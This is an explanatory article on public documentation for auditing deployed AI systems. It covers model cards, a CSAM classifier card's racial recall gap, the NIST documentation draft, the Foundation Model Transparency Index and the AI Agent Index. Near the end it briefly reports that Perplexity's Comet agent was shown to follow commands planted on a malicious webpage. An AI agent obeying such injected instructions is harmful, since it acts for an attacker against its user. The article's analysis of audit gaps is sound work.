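# Public availability of audit documentation for deployed AI systems

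## What an auditor needs to know, and which documents say it

An audit of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is a structured check of the system, or of the organisation behind it, against a stated standard, which can be a law, a technical norm or a commitment the organisation has made. An auditor needs the system's audit documentation, which consists of records such as descriptions of the data that went into the system, reports of earlier tests, version histories and usage logs. Most of these records come from the developer, the organisation that builds a model or system. The rest come from the deployer, the organisation that puts the system to use. For example, a company that writes software to warn of sepsis is a developer, and a hospital that runs the software on its wards is a deployer.

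An organisation can disclose a document publicly, to anyone who looks for it, or confidentially, only to a regulator, a customer or an assessor under contract. Many records never leave the organisation. The people with most reason to doubt a system, such as rejected job applicants, are seldom regulators or customers, so they can check only what is public.

### Eight items and five documents

Suppose a developer publishes only one figure for its model, an accuracy of 95%. An auditor can do little with that figure when judging whether the model is fit for a particular job. The auditor also needs to know the model's intended use, which version the developer tested, what data it used for training and testing, how it counted errors, the results for different groups or regions, what has changed since release, and how deployers actually use the model.

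Five kinds of document are meant to give auditors this information. A datasheet describes one dataset's origin, contents, collection, uses and limits. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed it in *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), by analogy with the sheets that manufacturers supply with electronic components. A model card describes one model's intended uses, test results and limits. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), by Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, introduced the format and asked developers to break their results down by group. A system card covers a whole system as deployed, including the safeguards around the model and the safety tests. For instance, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) covers an image generator and the "safety stack" around it. However, developers often call a long model card a system card. An evaluation report describes what the testers measured,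 on which data, how, and with what result. An audit report is the auditor's account of the whole check, including the standard and the findings. The published version may be shorter than the one the client receives.

| What the auditor must know | Why | Where it should be |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | A model fit for one job can be unfit for another | Model card |
| Version | Test results hold for the version under test | Model card or system card |
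| Training data | Models tend to do worse on cases that were rare in training | Datasheet |
| Test data | Easy or familiar test cases flatter a model | Datasheet, evaluation report |
| Metrics | Different measures count different errors | Evaluation report, model card |
| Results by group or region | Good results for most cases can outweigh bad ones for a few | Model card, evaluation report |
| Changes since release | An update can make old results worthless | Change log, kept with the model card |
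| Actual use | Deployers choose their own settings and purposes | Deployer's records, audit report; system card in part |

Actual use is the hardest of these to find in published documents. Developers write most of their documents at or before release, before anyone has used the system, and the deployers who later know how it performs have often published no comparable documents. Documents that cover the other items may still leave out what an auditor needs. The Foundation Model Transparency Index shows that developers complete such documents very unevenly.

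The need for results by group follows from arithmetic. Overall accuracy is an average of the accuracies for each group, weighted by the group's share of the cases. Let the model be right in 98% of cases for nine-tenths of the people it assesses and in 68% for the remaining tenth:

0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 68% = 88.2% + 6.8% = 95%

The model is 95% accurate overall, so it makes 500 errors in 10,000 cases. The large group has 180 errors in 9,000 cases, an error rate of 2%. The small group has 320 errors in 1,000 cases, which is 64% of all errors and an error rate of 32%, sixteen times as high. An auditor could not work this out from the overall accuracy. For a group that makes up a tenth of the cases, 95% overall is compatible with any accuracy from 50% (if the model is perfect for everyone else) to 100%. For a group that makes up a twentieth, the accuracy could be as low as zero. The smaller the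 group, the less the overall accuracy limits the range of possible results for it, and an auditor without separate results for each group would have to rerun the test.

### A model card for a child-safety classifier

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a model card for a classifier that detects images of child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Online platforms look for these images in two ways. Hash matching compares each upload with digital fingerprints of images that investigators have already verified, so it cannot find new images. A classifier estimates how likely an image is to contain abuse, even if nobody has seen the image before. Platforms have come to depend more on classifiers as offenders make new material, some of it with generative AI.

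Before OpenAI published its model card, makers of CSAM classifiers had told outsiders almost nothing about how well their classifiers work. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) describes the card as the first for any CSAM classifier. ROOST is not a neutral judge, because it was OpenAI's partner at the launch, makes Coop, a free tool for reviewing and reporting CSAM, and had campaigned for cards of this kind. *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety*, a Tech Policy Press article by staff of ROOST and others, offers one explanation for the lack of information. It says that hundreds of general-purpose models compete for customers, and developers that published their results won trust, but the market for child-safety tools is very concentrated, so customers who want better documentation have few other suppliers.

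The card has sections on the classifier's architecture, the definitions behind its categories, the make-up and handling of the dataset, the removal of duplicate images, training, several kinds of evaluation, intended uses and known limitations. These cover most of the auditor's list. There is no section for changes since release, as expected for a card published on release day.

The two most important measures for reading the results are recall, the share of abusive images that the classifier flags, and precision, the share of flagged images that are abusive. According to Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, OpenAI gives results by estimated age, race and sex, and the differences by race are large. The main detection signal caught about 61.3% of the abusive images tagged as showing Black children, compared with between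 84.5% and 90.3% for the other racial groups in the card. An overall recall figure could still have looked good, for the reason given above.

It is unclear how much of the gap would appear on a real platform. Rodriguez and colleagues make their conclusion conditional on the test set being realistic, and they note that US racial categories do not measure what a person looks like. They also suspect that rival classifiers have similar gaps, but nobody can confirm this while the rivals publish no cards. Three of the article's five authors, Camille François of ROOST, Margaret Mitchell and J. Nathan Matias, had argued for such cards before, which may have influenced their praise for this one. The disparity is harder to discount, because OpenAI measured it and had strong commercial reasons not to disclose it.

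OpenAI also compared the classifier with its existing tool on images that users had uploaded. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images and find roughly as many abusive ones, making a flagged image about twice as likely to contain abuse. These figures are consistent, since finding the same number of abusive images with 52% as many flags raises precision by a factor of 1.9. However, the figures are relative, and the comparison would not include abusive images that both tools missed.

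Early users ran their own tests, but each reported a different metric, so the results can't be ranked against one another. At fal, which hosts generative models, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as new abuse material, which is a measure of precision. SafetyKit, a moderation company, found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children, which measures recall for only one type of image. At invideo AI, a video-making service, one in four flagged cases led to a ban, a rate that depends as much on the company's rules for banning people as on the classifier.

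The classifier estimates a likelihood, and the platform chooses the threshold above which it will act. A lower threshold catches more abuse but produces more false alarms. A safety team can use the card's recall and precision figures to choose a threshold and plan staffing. If an older tool sent 10,000 images a month to human reviewers and the platform's traffic resembled OpenAI's, the new classifier would send about 5,200. The team can also add other checks where the classifier is weak. ROOST notes that results are worse for images of the youngest children and for some demographic groups, and that OpenAI had not tested the classifier on video.

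ROOST also points to OpenAI's warning that precision on a test set can differ greatly from precision on live traffic. For example, a hypothetical classifier might flag 90% of abusive images and mistakenly flag 1% of innocent ones. On a test set with 1,000 images of each kind, it would flag 900 abusive images and 10 innocent ones, a precision of 99%. On a million uploads of which 1,000 are abusive, it would still flag 900 abusive images but also 9,990 innocent ones, and its precision would drop to about 8% because abusive images are much rarer in the uploads. A safety team that had planned its reviewing around the 99% figure would have more than ten times the work it expected. An auditor therefore needs to know the composition of the test data to interpret the precision figure.

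### Documentation, access and auditability

The images behind these figures can never be published, because possessing them is a crime in most of the world and each viewing harms the children in them again. OpenAI trained and tested the classifier on access-controlled data from past cases, with help from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a US nonprofit that receives reports of such material. Readers of the card can learn how OpenAI composed the test set but cannot rerun the test on it.

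Documentation is the set of records about a system, while access is the ability to query the model, inspect its code or data, or question the people who built it. Auditability depends on both, and is the degree to which a competent outsider could test the claims made about the system and reach a conclusion. An auditor with good documentation but no access can only repeat the developer's figures. If the auditor can query a model but does not know its intended use or version, there is nothing to measure it against. An open-weight model, for example, is one whose trained parameters anybody can download, but it may come with no account of its training data.

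OpenAI's classifier is well documented by the standards of its field, but access to it is partial. OpenAI offers it free to organisations that apply and are approved, which requires a way to review flagged images and report them to NCMEC. These organisations can measure precision on their own traffic by having reviewers check what the classifier flagged, as fal did. Recall is harder to measure because it requires a collection of known abusive images, which only a few bodies may lawfully hold. An independent audit of the figures by race would have to go through one of those bodies. In the card, OpenAI calls for shared, independent benchmarking of all such tools, and ROOST has begun research on their accuracy, led by the scientist Rebecca Portnoff.

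Coop at least makes missing documentation noticeable. It shows users a model card for every outside tool they connect to it, with empty fields where the maker has supplied nothing.

### Reasons to publish and reasons not to

In July 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued a draft standard on public documentation, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (NIST AI 300-1; Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026). It sets out eleven kinds of outcome that depend on what an organisation documents and releases. It does not sort these into benefits and drawbacks. Each can turn out well or badly, and the same result may please one party and hurt another. For example, only some developers welcome documentation that lets other people build on a model.

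Several of the outcomes are nonetheless the usual reasons for publishing. People who might use a model can judge whether it suits their purpose and choose safeguards to match its known risks. Outsiders can examine the organisation's decisions, especially about which risks to accept and which to reduce. Readers may come to trust the product. Writing the documents also helps the organisation itself. It brings together information that was scattered among teams, and an engineer who has to explain how the tests cover the intended uses may notice a use that no test covers. Amironesei and Dunietz add that staff often behave differently when they expect their decisions to become visible. They think this can raise outsiders' trust even if the document is never published. That seems optimistic for an auditor, who would have only the organisation's word that the document exists.

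Rodriguez and colleagues also argue that without published results, nobody can say whether one system is better than another or whether the field as a whole is improving. They cite research on other kinds of image recognition, where greater transparency reduced racial bias.

The case against publication rests on four main concerns, all of which appear in the NIST draft.

- **Trade secrets.** Details of a dataset can allow competitors to infer what products a company is developing.
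- **Privacy.** A full description of training data may expose the people in it. Even the internal work carries a risk, because staff who compile the information can end up identifying individuals without authorisation, or copying sensitive data to places with weak controls.
- **Misuse.** Test results that help a customer assess a model can help an attacker too. The list of weak spots in a CSAM classifier's card shows a platform where to add human reviewers, and it shows an offender where detection is poorest.
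- **Cost.** Documentation takes time and money and can delay a release, which is a particular burden for developers who update their models every few weeks. It can also save time later, when colleagues need the same information.

Rodriguez and colleagues write that companies also fear criticism or legal liability, though they are less ready to say so. The company that publishes first is exposed alone, which ROOST and its co-authors have called a "tragedy of first movers": OpenAI now has a documented racial disparity to answer for, while competitors whose tools may be worse have none on record. Rodriguez and colleagues reply that hiding a risk does not remove it. That is true, but it does not change the incentive for a single company. A duty imposed on all makers at once would do more to change that incentive than an appeal to their conscience.

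Concerns about secrecy, privacy and misuse are reasons to withhold particular facts, such as the sources of a dataset or the exact method of an attack, or to give them only to a regulator or a contracted assessor. Amironesei and Dunietz expect public documents to be less complete than those for customers, partners and regulators. These concerns do not seem to justify withholding a version number, a dated list of changes or, in most cases, a table of error rates by group. Cost is a weaker reason than it looks for large organisations, because they need thorough internal records anyway and the extra expense of publication is mainly in editing those records and keeping them current. It can be a real obstacle for a small developer.

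Amironesei and Dunietz also describe trade-offs that remain even for an organisation willing to publish everything it lawfully can. A thorough document is hard for laypeople to read and goes out of date sooner because it contains more to update. They suggest separate versions for different audiences, though these take more work to maintain. They want any document that includes information from after the release to show the date of its last update.

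### What the NIST templates ask for

The draft contains one template for datasets and one for models, which roughly correspond to the datasheet and the model card. The dataset template has seven main fields: identification, intended use, usage rights, composition and origin, evaluation, maintenance, and governance. The model template has eight, with design and training in place of composition and origin. Both templates require only identification, so a document that identified a model and contained nothing else would conform.

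For organisations that want firmer guidance, Amironesei and Dunietz add default profiles, which are more detailed versions with subfields. The dataset profile requires information on composition and origin, on any personal information the provider knows is in the data, and on quality if the provider intends the dataset for a definite task. The looser model profile only recommends entries for purpose, training data, test data and metrics, and for the version if outsiders can use the model. Results by group, the change log, reports on performance after release and information about third-party evaluation are optional. Since recommended fields can stay empty, a developer could leave out every test result and still meet the default profile for models.

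Anyone may write a profile for a particular field or risk level. It can make optional entries required, but it cannot relax the base template. For example, a group of hospitals could write a profile that requires error rates by patient group, and buy only from suppliers who conform to it.

The draft is not legally binding. The word "shall" marks what a document must contain if its publisher wants to claim conformity. NIST asked for comments by 16 September 2026 and plans to pass a finished version to INCITS/AI, the private-sector committee that represents the United States in international work on AI standards. Standards committees may change the draft if they take it up, and any resulting standard will also be voluntary.

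The draft also covers only models, not whole systems. It defines a model as its architecture and trained parameters alone, which excludes a filter that screens a chatbot's answers before the user sees them, even though the user never uses the model without it. Amironesei and Dunietz give two reasons for this limit. Practice in documenting systems is less mature, and there is too little literature for a standard to build on. They also found no principled way to include some of the surrounding components and leave out others. They invite suggestions on how to widen the scope.

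Developers such as OpenAI already publish system cards, but the cards have no common format. This is a serious gap for an auditor, because much of what happens to people depends on parts of the system outside the model. For example, two platforms can run the same CSAM classifier. One sets a cautious threshold, has trained reviewers check every flag, records each decision and hears appeals. The other closes accounts automatically. Both have the same model card, and if the second platform closed a user's account over an innocent family photograph, the card would not describe the step that went wrong.

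## The Foundation Model Transparency Index: what model developers publish

Researchers from Stanford, Princeton, MIT and Berkeley use the Foundation Model Transparency Index to score companies on how much they publish about their foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data that serve as the basis for many products. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025), gave thirteen companies an average of 41 points out of 100. No 2026 edition seems to have appeared by early December 2026, so the latest scores cover models from mid-2025.

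### How the index works

The index has 100 indicators, each a yes-or-no question worth one point. In the 2025 edition, 34 indicators cover what goes into a model, such as data, labour, computing power and money. Another 30 cover the model itself, including its design, abilities, risks and release. The last 36 cover what happens after release, such as who uses the model and how the company enforces its rules.

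A company earns a point for disclosing a fact, even if the fact is unflattering. It can also earn one by stating that it has nothing to disclose. For example, IBM received three points on newly commissioned human-made training data because it said it had acquired none. On some indicators, a company can earn the point just by explaining that a contract forbids disclosure or that another party, such as its cloud provider, holds the information.

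In April 2025 the index team contacted 23 developers. Seven agreed to write reports answering every question and had four to six weeks to do so. The team then chose six other important developers and compiled reports on them from websites, model cards, papers and regulatory filings. An AI agent built on Anthropic's Claude searched the same kinds of sources. For each company, it found more information than the human searchers on an average of 13 indicators and less on eight, but people had to check its findings because some looked relevant but were not. The remaining ten developers, including Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia, did not take part, and one company said its team was too busy.

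Two members of the team scored each answer separately. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 decisions and settled the rest by discussion. Each company then had a week to respond to its draft scores and the reasons for them, and further emails and meetings often followed. Companies could contest a score, clarify an answer or disclose something new. On average they did so for 18.9 indicators and gained 9.7 points, though AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, gained 19.

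A score therefore depends partly on how much work the company puts in. The seven companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points, and the other six averaged 25. Some of this gap comes from the method, since outsiders are unlikely to find an organisation chart that a company has never published. But Wan and colleagues also compared the groups on six indicators that a company can meet only by publishing something, such as its terms of use. The companies that wrote reports met 4.6 of these on average and the others met 3.5, which suggests that the others are also somewhat less open in general.

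### One question, three answers

The first indicator covers how the developer acquired its training data. The scoring rule lists six methods: using existing public datasets, crawling the web, using data from the developer's own products, licensing data, having people create new data, and generating data with models. It also has a category for any other method.

Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) publishes the companies' answers with the scorers' reasons. In CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report*, IBM earned the point by naming four of the six methods: public datasets, crawling, licensing and generation with models. Readers can see from this which methods IBM used and which it did not.

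OpenAI's answer failed because the scorers found the exact methods unclear. The answer, as given in Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, is a sentence from the system card for the o3 and o4-mini models. It mentions public information from the internet, information that OpenAI partners with others to access, and information that users, trainers or researchers "provide or generate". A reader cannot tell, for example, whether OpenAI also trained o3 on the output of other models.

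The answer in Stanford CRFM's *AI21 Transparency Report* is also a single sentence, but it passed. It names public data, licensed data, model-generated data and data from AI21's own products. Its reference to publicly available data is as vague as OpenAI's, since it could mean ready-made datasets or crawling. The rest of the answer fits the list better, which is probably why it passed. Other scorers might have decided differently, so small differences between companies' totals should not carry much weight.

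### Three editions and thirteen companies

In the first edition, published in October 2023, ten developers averaged 37 out of 100 based on information that was already public, and the top score was 54. For *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues scored 14 developers on the same 100 indicators, but asked the companies to write reports. The average rose to 58 and the top score to 85. Companies released new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each, so asking for reports produced much of the improvement.

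The 2025 average of 41 hides a very wide spread.

| Company and model | Score in 2025 | Change since 2024 | Model weights | First report by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, Granite 3.3 | 95 | +31 | Open | Company |
| Writer, Palmyra X5 | 72 | +16 | Closed | Company |
| AI21 Labs, Jamba 1.6 | 66 | Down by less than 10 | Open | Company |
| Anthropic, Claude 4 | 46 | −5 | Closed | Index team |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 | 41 | −6 | Closed | Company |
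| Amazon, Nova Premier | 39 | −2 | Closed | Company |
| OpenAI, o3 | 35 | −14 | Closed | Company |
| DeepSeek, R1 | 32 | New | Open | Index team |
| Meta, Llama 4 | 31 | −29 | Open | Company |
| Alibaba, Qwen 3 | 26 | New | Open | Index team |
| Mistral, Medium 3 | 18 | −37 | Closed | Index team |
| Midjourney, V7 | 14 | New | Closed | Index team |
| xAI, Grok 3 | 14 | New | Closed | Index team |

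The top three companies all sell mainly to other businesses. A business that builds a product on a model takes on some of the model's risks, so it has reason to ask about the training data and safety tests, which consumers rarely do. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which have far more resources than Writer or AI21, all scored between 31 and 46. Wan and colleagues suspect that these companies want to avoid ranking at the bottom but see little benefit in ranking at the top.

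IBM met all 34 indicators on what goes into a model, while Midjourney and Mistral met none. Wan and colleagues conclude that a company's own choices matter more than pressures on the whole industry. IBM's result shows that a company can disclose this much and stay in business, but it is weaker evidence about how much the same disclosure would hurt OpenAI or Google. The model behind most of IBM's figures has 8 billion parameters and cost about $10 million to build, by IBM's estimate. Competitors would probably learn less from its details than from those of a leading model.

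### Data, computing power, energy and use

Companies disclosed least about the properties of their training data, meeting 15% of those indicators on average. They met 25% of the indicators on usage data, 26% on computing, 29% on the model's users and impact, and 31% on how they acquired their data.

Eight of the thirteen developers met none of the five indicators on data properties, which cover the data's size, languages and subject matter, outside access to it, and whether anyone could recreate it. IBM estimates that 80% of its documents, excluding code, are in English and 0.19% are in Arabic, so an auditor of an Arabic-language service built on its model would know to test its Arabic carefully. OpenAI gives no breakdown by language that an auditor could use in this way.

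Companies have reasons not to disclose their data sources. Copyright owners have sued several of them, and a list of sources could help others bring claims. Google also argues that attackers who know where a developer gets its data could plant harmful material there. Anthropic's standard answer for 27 indicators was that the information is proprietary.

Developers measure the computing power used in training in floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single steps of arithmetic. Nine companies said who provides their computers, but only IBM and Writer said how many FLOPs the final training run took. Developers disclose the least about computing power for the models that outside researchers believe used the most. Google says it withholds the number of FLOPs because competitors could combine it with the model's size and a summary of its data to work out Google's methods.

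Ten companies disclosed none of the main facts about the environmental effects of building their models. Meta put the emissions from training Llama 4 at 1,999 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, before counting its purchases of renewable energy. Only IBM and Writer gave figures for both energy and water. IBM also explained its method, so anyone can repeat the calculation for its Granite 3.0 8B model. It starts with GPU-hours, meaning one processor running for one hour:

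832,102 GPU-hours × 0.7 kW × 1.3 = about 757,000 kWh of electricity

757,000 kWh × 2.83 litres = about 2.1 million litres of water

Each processor draws 0.7 kW, and the factor of 1.3 accounts for cooling and other overheads in the data centre. The last figure, 2.83 litres, is the water IBM's data centre used per kilowatt-hour in April 2025.

These numbers cover only the final training run of one model. IBM says developing the whole Granite 3.0 family, including experiments, took 7.7 million GPU-hours. The same multiplication gives about 7 million kWh, more than nine times as much as the single run. Using the models takes more energy. Some companies publish the footprint of a typical query, but calculating a total also requires the number of queries, and no company publishes detailed usage figures for its flagship model.

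On other aspects of use, Wan and colleagues single out Anthropic for publishing an analysis of a million conversations with Claude. Writer met every indicator on usage data and IBM met 80% of them, but both told the team that they lack information on how much their customers use the models and for what purposes. The companies earned these high scores by disclosing that gap, so an auditor would still have to get the information from the customers.

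### Why published test results are hard to use

All the companies except Midjourney published tests of what their models can do. Companies are keen to publish these because good results attract customers. A bad result on a risk test can lead to a lawsuit. Only AI21, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI tested for risks before release and published the results at the time of release.

Even the published results are hard to check. Small details, such as the wording of a prompt, can change a model's score considerably. Wan and colleagues therefore count a test as reproducible only if outsiders can obtain both the code and the prompts. AI21 and IBM met this standard for tests of capabilities, but only IBM met it for tests of risks.

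No company reported how far its test questions overlapped with its training data. A model may have memorised the answers to questions it saw in training, so overlap makes the score a poor guide to how the model handles new ones. For example, if 200 of a test's 1,000 questions were in the training data, a model might answer 190 of those correctly and 480 of the other 800. Its reported score would be 67%, but its score on the new questions would be only 60%. Only someone with access to the training data can measure the overlap directly, for example by searching for identical strings of words. IBM told the index team that it had not measured overlap for its Granite 3 models and planned to do so for Granite 4.

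Companies also publish little evidence on whether their safety measures work. Eight companies listed the measures they had applied in the later stages of training, and five of them matched each measure to a risk. Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI received the point for showing how much difference the measures made. IBM's point is questionable because it offered no comparison. It explained that it did not test the model before applying the measures because a model at that stage cannot yet follow instructions.

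Five companies name the outside parties they hire to test for risks, and IBM also describes the terms. It pays two security firms, which send their findings directly to IBM. Two organisations that run public rankings of models show IBM its results privately. IBM can then decide not to have them published, and readers of such rankings cannot tell which results a company has held back.

### How much of the decline is real

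Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) announced the 2025 results under the headline *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025). Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the average score fell 17 points, but the 2025 edition covered different companies and used different questions.

Most of the fall comes from a change in which companies were scored. The four newcomers averaged 21.5 points, while the five companies that dropped out had averaged more than 60 in 2024. Among the nine companies in both editions, IBM and Writer gained a combined 47 points, six others lost a combined 93, and AI21 lost fewer than ten. The nine lost between five and six points on average, about a third of the overall fall.

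Mistral accounts for much of the remaining loss, and the other eight companies lost only about two points each on average. In 2024 Mistral wrote its own report and disclosed the weights of Mistral 7B. In 2025 it wrote no report, and the team scored Medium 3, a closed model.

The indicators also became harder to satisfy, so a company that published the same information as before could lose points. Of the 100 indicators in the 2025 edition, 55 are new, 36 are altered, merged or split versions of old ones, and nine are unchanged. For example, in 2024 a company could earn a point for any clear description of several capabilities, but in 2025 it had to list the capabilities it had specifically worked on in the later stages of training.

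Nine unchanged indicators are too few to measure a trend, so the best evidence that developers have stopped disclosing information comes from comparing their individual answers across years. AI21 is a clear case, even though it has the third-highest score. In Stanford CRFM's *AI21 Labs* (2024), the company said it had trained its Jurassic-2 model on 1.2 trillion tokens (the pieces of text that a language model processes), using 6 × 10²³ FLOPs of computing and between 570,000 and 760,000 kWh of electricity. AI21 gave none of these numbers for Jamba, the model scored in 2025, and on environmental effects it referred instead to its computing providers' sustainability programmes. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but did not name a provider in 2025. Meta described the kinds of behaviour it restricted in Llama 2 in a technical report, but it published neither such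 a description nor a technical report for Llama 4.

Some of the losses are less serious for an auditor. Wan and colleagues count Meta's hardware disclosure as a step back because Meta had previously given the number of processors, 16,000, and now gave only their type and the total hours they ran, 7.38 million. The hours are more useful than the number of processors for estimating energy use. At 0.7 kW per processor, they come to about 5.2 million kWh, excluding cooling.

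Companies have also become less willing to take part. In 2024, 14 of the 19 developers that the team contacted submitted reports (74%), compared with seven of 23 (30%) in 2025. The team contacted a somewhat different group in 2025, but all seven that submitted reports had also taken part the year before. Overall, the evidence points to a real decline in transparency that is much smaller than 17 points and is concentrated in Meta, Mistral and OpenAI.

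### Disclosure, truth and usefulness

One objection to the index is that it counts what companies disclose regardless of whether the disclosures are true or useful. Wan and colleagues partly agree, saying that companies earned points in earlier editions for useless statements, such as that a language model is capable of "text generation". They responded by defining more precisely what a company must disclose, requiring open code and prompts for reproducible tests, and giving companies a sample answer for each indicator. The answers became more specific and easier to compare.

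These changes make the disclosures more useful but not more reliable, because the team's method has no step for checking whether an answer is true. IBM reports that it trained Granite 3.0 8B on 768 GPUs over 120 days. Running all of them the whole time would have taken about 2.2 million GPU-hours, but IBM reports 832,102. The difference may have a simple explanation, such as long interruptions or fewer GPUs for part of the period. IBM received points for both answers. Its energy and water estimates depend on the lower figure, and they also describe Granite 3.0, although the index lists IBM's model as Granite 3.3.

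The same example shows why disclosure is worth counting. Outsiders can spot the mismatch and ask IBM about it because IBM published the numbers. They can't do the same for OpenAI, which disclosed neither the number of processors nor the hours.

A more serious problem for auditors is that every indicator counts equally. All thirteen companies publish terms of use and a change log, and each counts as much as a measurement of the overlap between training and test data. None of the 100 indicators specifically covers test results by group, so a developer could score 100 without publishing the kind of table that revealed the racial gap in OpenAI's CSAM classifier.

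CRFM also has partnerships with Google and IBM. Wan and colleagues disclose this and say it did not affect the scores. Readers who doubt IBM's score of 95 can read the answers alongside the scorers' reasons.

### Open-weight models

Five of the thirteen companies let anyone download the weights of the model the team scored. These five averaged 50 points, compared with 35 for the other eight, largely because IBM and AI21 scored 95 and 66. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba, whose open models are much more prominent, scored about 30.

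Releasing a model's weights discloses some information almost automatically, because anyone who downloads the model can see its size and architecture. All five companies that release weights met at least three of the four indicators on basic model information, while Amazon, Google and OpenAI met none. An auditor can also run new tests on a downloaded model without asking the developer, including tests that compare results across groups.

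The same five companies disclose much less about their training data. Only IBM met more than one of the five indicators on data properties. An auditor may therefore unknowingly test one of their models with questions from its training data. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta also did not publish risk evaluations alongside their models.

Even IBM's data is not fully open. IBM received the point for describing its data well enough for others to reassemble it, but the rule covers only datasets that are public or available from third parties. IBM also used its own datasets, which it has not released.

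Many smaller open-weight models have thinner documentation. In *What's documented in AI?* (2024), Weixin Liang and colleagues analysed 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing such models. Developers filled in the section on training most often, and those on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation least often. The researchers also wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had poor cards or none, and adding these cards was moderately associated with more downloads. If better cards attract users, developers have a reason to write them even when the law doesn't require it.

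Two years later, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the training-data documentation, or "data recipe", that the Open Source Initiative, which defines open-source software, requires of open-source AI. Its introduction describes a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, the data and the training code. Full release is therefore possible, at least for a developer with public funding.

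## The AI Agent Index: what is published about thirty deployed products

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over several steps with little supervision, choosing and using tools such as a web browser or a customer database. A chatbot can draft an email about a refund, but an agent can look up the order, issue the refund and send the email.

A card for the underlying model omits much of what an agent's auditor needs to know. The company that builds the product, which often isn't the one that trained the model, connects the tools, sets the permissions, adds safeguards, decides which actions need a person's approval and chooses what to log. The same model may be harmless in an agent that can only read a calendar and risky in one that can make payments. Practitioners who took part in *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026) therefore wanted "agent cards" that list the tools an agent can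 reach, its level of autonomy, and evidence that it has only the permissions it needs.

### Thirty agents and 45 fields

Staufer, Feng and colleagues, in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, recorded what the public could find out about thirty prominent agents. They used AI models with web search to collect 95 candidates, then screened them. An agent had to be able to make at least three tool calls without help and to change its environment as well as read it. It also had to be important, as shown, for example, by at least 10,000 searches for it or a developer worth at least $1 billion. Finally, anyone had to be able to use it for general tasks without programming skills, which ruled out specialised products such as legal research agents.

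Twelve of the thirty are chat products, such as ChatGPT Agent and Claude Code. Five work mainly by operating a browser or a device, and thirteen are enterprise platforms that businesses use to build their own agents.

The index has 45 fields for each agent, or 1,350 in all. They cover the product, the company, the technology, the agent's autonomy, its safety, and how it interacts with websites and other software. Seven of the researchers filled them in from public documents, websites and demonstrations, and a colleague checked each entry. The researchers did not test the agents. On 12 December 2025 they sent the companies their draft entries and asked for corrections by 11 January. About 23% responded, but only four of the thirty gave substantive comments.

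### Where the gaps are

Staufer and colleagues found no information for 227 of the 1,350 entries (17%). Developers disclose much more about what their agents do than about how they tested them. In the eight safety fields, 135 of 240 entries are empty (56%), compared with 92 of the other 1,110 (about 8%).

| Type of agent | Number of agents | Safety fields with no information |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 12 | 42 of 96 (44%) |
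| Browser | 5 | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| Enterprise | 13 | 69 of 104 (66%) |

One of the eight safety fields covers known incidents, and an empty entry there may just mean that nothing has gone wrong. Excluding that field barely changes the share of empty entries, with 113 of the remaining 210 empty (54%).

The developers of 25 of the thirty agents disclose no internal safety test results, and there is no information on third-party testing for 23. Other kinds of assurance are more common: eighteen agents have a programme for outsiders to report security flaws, and all but five have documented claims of compliance with a standard, often one for information security. A security certificate is useful to a customer worried about data leaks, but it does not show how often an agent misinterprets an instruction and deletes the wrong file.

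Staufer and colleagues say four agents have their own system cards: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. That count is probably too high. Elsewhere in the paper they say that only ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use have a dedicated card, and the latter is not on their list of thirty under that name. Their entry for Claude Code cites a section on agentic misuse in the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, which covers a model rather than the agent.

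Claude Code is the only agent with information in all eight safety fields, but four of those entries refer to the Opus 4.5 card. Users can run Claude Code on any Claude model, so the card's results may not apply to the model a user has chosen. Manus and Moonshot AI's Kimi OK Computer have information in only one safety field each.

According to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, thirteen of the agents have "frontier levels of autonomy", and only the four credited with system cards disclose any safety evaluation of the agent itself. Perplexity's Comet, a browser that carries out tasks for its user, is among the most autonomous. Staufer and colleagues found no safety evaluation or third-party test of it. In 2025, security researchers showed that Comet could follow commands written on a malicious webpage, an attack known as prompt injection. Perplexity has published research on defending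 against such attacks, but no results that an auditor could use to judge how well Comet resists them.

### One agent, three organisations

HubSpot sells software for managing customer relationships. Its Breeze platform lets a business create agents by filling in templates, and at the end of 2025 it ran only on OpenAI's models. One of its agents, the Prospecting Agent, researches potential customers and tailors its outreach to each one. If it contacted someone who had asked the business to leave them alone, an auditor might want to know why.

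| The auditor's question | Who could answer | What the public can find |
|---|---|---|
| What data did the developer use to train the model? | OpenAI | For o3, a description too vague to earn a point from Stanford CRFM |
| Which model does the agent use? | HubSpot | A page of models sorted by product and use |
| How well does the agent follow instructions when using HubSpot's tools? | HubSpot | No test results that Staufer and colleagues could find |
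| Did a person have to approve the message? | The business | Only the default, which is to require approval |
| What did the agent read and do beforehand? | HubSpot and the business, if they kept logs | Nothing about an individual run |

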